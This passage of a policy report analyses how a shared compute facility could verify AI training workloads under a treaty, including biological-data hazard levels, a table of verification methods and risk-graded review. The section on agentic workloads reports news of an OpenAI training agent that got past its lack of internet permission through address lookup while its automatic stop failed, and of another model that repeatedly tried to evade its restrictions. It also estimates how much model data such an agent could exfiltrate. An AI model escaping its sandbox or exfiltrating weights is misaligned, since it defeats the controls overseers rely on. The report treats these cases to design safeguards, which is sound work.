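Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting biological data into five levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of data, which anyone could use freely. Level 4 covers data from which a model could learn what would make a pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains. Users would need an accredited identity at level 2 and above. At levels 3 and 4 they would also need approval for each use and would work inside a trusted research environment.

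Some evidence suggests that such data make a difference. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2, a model of genomes, did poorly on human viruses when its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Further training on human viruses improved its predictions. But leaving data out does not fully protect against misuse. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes tests in which ESM3, a protein model, often reconstructed known hazardous proteins even though its developers had removed sensitive sequences from its training data.

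The ministry's case casts doubt on the assumption that more disclosure always makes screening safer. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the application hides a weapons project. Each person who reads the data has a 50% chance of noticing, and a 0.5% chance of leaking or misusing what they learn. If the readers act independently and both outcomes would do equal harm, the total risk with *n* readers is roughly

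2% × 0.5^*n* + (1 − 0.995^*n*).

The risk is 2.0% with no readers, 1.5% with one or two, 1.7% with three and 2.1% with four, so four readers are worse than none. These numbers are invented, but the risk will have a minimum whenever each extra reader finds less than the last but adds a similar risk of a leak.

The facility can lower the risk by choosing readers who already know the hazard, such as virologists from states that hold similar data. They could read a sample in the ministry's own laboratory, much as IAEA inspectors read sensitive design documents on a state's premises. The same reasoning applies, to a lesser extent, to the firm. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research into more efficient training because it lets developers do more under the cap. If the firm's method makes training more efficient, a reviewer who leaked it would harm the firm and also weaken the treaty.

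Replacing human readers with programs removes only part of the hazard. *BioTIER* (2026) presents questions for testing whether AI models refuse dangerous biological requests, and its access policy requires extra vetting before biosecurity researchers can see the most hazardous ones. An AI reviewer that could judge the ministry's data might be capable enough in virology to be dangerous, so the facility would have to guard the reviewer's weights too.

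The ministry would therefore file only a hazard level and a general purpose. It should not make the final decision on the level, because a state could exaggerate the danger to avoid inspection. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent board of experts to write the classification rules for the United States, with guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. An international board could do the same for the facility. An agreed check would then read the data in an enclave and release only its estimate of the level and a yes or no on whether the data fit the stated purpose.

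This would catch a ministry that used more computing than it declared, and probably one that described level 4 data as harmless. It would not catch a weapons programme that used the same data and code as vaccine research, since a model that predicts which changes defeat a vaccine is useful for both. Intelligence agencies or a whistleblower would be more likely to discover the programme's purpose.

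Bloomfield and colleagues would also ban the export of raw weights from any model trained on highly hazardous data. The ministry would have to leave its finished model at the facility and query it there, and the host state would have a dangerous model on its territory for years. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that keeping data hidden throughout research, even with confidential computing, is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. The ministry might reasonably prefer to run the job in its own data centre under inspection.

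Delay could also lead to deaths. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the proposed levels would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. The facility would need a similar exception, though this would relax its controls when the data were most in demand.

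### The methods compared

The table draws together the results for all three applicants.

| Method | Assurance gained | Secrets exposed | Parties trusted | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty of secrecy | None about the workload | None by itself | Staff, and states that would prosecute them | Low | In use at the IAEA and OPCW |
| Managed access and information barriers | High for a known signature, low for purpose | Little | Builders of the instrument | Moderate | In use for nuclear and chemical inspection, not for AI |
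| Full code reading | High for code, low for weights | Algorithms and plans | Reviewers | Very high: about one evaluation per employee a year at Banbury | In use |
| Summary review, with audits of one run in ten | Low: 8% chance of catching one lie | The plan, and everything in audited runs | The applicant, except in audits | Low | Summaries in use |
| Usage records | A ceiling on computing, and signs of hidden training | Architecture and batch size | Operators of the meters | Low | Billing records in use, detectors in trials |
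| Confidential computing alone | Shows which program runs, not whether it is permitted | None, unless an attacker reaches the machine | Chip maker and guards | Training steps 13% to 24% longer on one machine | On sale, but weak against physical attack |
| Agreed check in an enclave | High for counts, uncertain for purpose | A few bits per check | Chip maker, guards and authors of the check | About 3% more computing for a small AI reviewer | Small trials on finished models |
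| Spot re-runs | Good against widespread faking, poor against one false segment | Files, to the trusted cluster only | Guards of the cluster | About 5% more computing | Small experiments |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | Very high for the committed model | Architecture | Authors of the test | Hours on one chip | Prototypes |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Very high for rules that are calculations | Almost none | Nobody at the facility | More than 100 times the training | No published proof of a full run |
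| Inviolable premises and divided keys | None about the workload | None | Several governments | Treaty, foreign staff | Treaties in use, untested for AI |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Unclear | Depends on the questions | Employees | Low | Ready |

The last row matters more than its modest entries suggest. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get round chip- and sensor-based verification until researchers make substantial progress, whereas programmes that rely on people need relatively little preparation. These programmes are also among the few that could reveal the ministry's purpose, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

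### When the workload writes new code

In all three applications, reviewers could examine the program before it started. They can examine less of the code in advance when a workload includes agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools and often by writing and running code. Suppose the firm lets its model practise by writing short diagnostic programs. If the model made five million attempts of 50 lines each, the facility would run 250 million lines that no reviewer had seen, compared with 10,000 in the approved program.

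An agent may also do things that nobody asked for. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It had no permission to use the internet, but it reached a public chatbot through the internet's address-lookup system, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert after about 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. Israel National News' *OpenAI halts training after AI model bypasses restrictions* reports that the automatic stop failed, so staff halted the run manually.

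OpenAI then found other cases of agents reaching outside services this way. Its monitoring had sometimes treated an attempt as unsuccessful because the agent didn't get the information it requested, even though the request had left the isolated area. The company added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent a repeat.

An enclave would not have prevented this, because it keeps outsiders from reading its contents but doesn't stop a program inside from sending data out. Over a fast link, an agent could have sent out the firm's whole model long before the alert. Over a link of one megabit per second, it could have sent about 1.1 GB in two and a half hours, which is about half a per cent of the weights but more than enough for all the training code.

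Reviewers can approve the conditions under which code that hasn't been written yet will run. They could limit new programs to listed functions, block outside connections, and repeat the agreed check whenever the machines save the weights, though each repeat might leak a little more information. The MIRI draft would also let the technical body approve a set of small changes before the run and order a pause if monitoring found worrying abilities or behaviour.

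The order to stop has to work, however. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", which tests whether agents told to stop have lost access and ceased all activity. The drill should include agents working as a team. The facility could hold one before each long run.

It could also make the chips stop by default unless they received a fresh permission every 15 minutes, so a lost or blocked message would halt the job. A two-week run would require 1,344 permissions. If the system wrongly withheld one in a thousand, the firm would have one or two needless stops and might lose a few hours of work each time. A hostile government that controlled the permissions could do much more damage, so the rules for withholding them would have to be fixed before the run.

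Short tests can miss such behaviour. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI paused internal use of another model that kept trying to get round its restrictions, and said it would test models over longer periods and build monitoring that can intervene. If the facility finds no problems with a workload on its first day, that is therefore only weak evidence that there will be none on day 13.

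### Grading scrutiny by risk

The three applicants need different treatment, and few facilities could hire enough reviewers to give every applicant the strictest. Suppose that of 500 applications a year, 400 need only automatic checks, 90 need a partial reading that takes a fifth as much work as a full one, and 10 need a full reading. At Banbury's pace, that would take about 28 reviewers, instead of the 500 needed to read every application in full. Most applicants also wouldn't have to show their code to anyone.

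But applicants would learn which features lead to a lighter check and design their workloads to have them. An applicant would disguise a forbidden run as a small medical project with an approved training program. Fully auditing a random sample of lowest-grade applications would make this riskier. Grades also reveal information. A rival that learned the ministry's application was in the highest grade could infer that the ministry held dangerous data.

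The MIRI draft provides for different verification methods at different data centres. The technical body would consider how likely a centre is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive centres might get more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues argue that this would make the treaty easier for armies and intelligence agencies to accept, but admit that treating centres differently could damage the treaty if states thought it unfair.

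The complaint would be partly justified. A military data centre full of AI chips would need close scrutiny because of its capabilities, but the secrets it holds would also be a reason to limit inspectors' access. If secrecy took priority, the states most able to cheat might face the lightest inspections. There is a similar long-standing dispute over nuclear inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons, and India, which never joined, calls the treaty discriminatory.

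Another clause in the draft limits the privilege. If the available methods can't give sufficient assurance about a site, its AI chips must be switched off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. A state could therefore choose a less revealing method of inspection, but that method would still have to give sufficient assurance for the chips to stay on. At the shared facility, the ministry could refuse to let foreign reviewers read its data, as long as an agreed check or a few acceptable virologists could settle the same questions. Otherwise, the ministry could not go ahead with the run.
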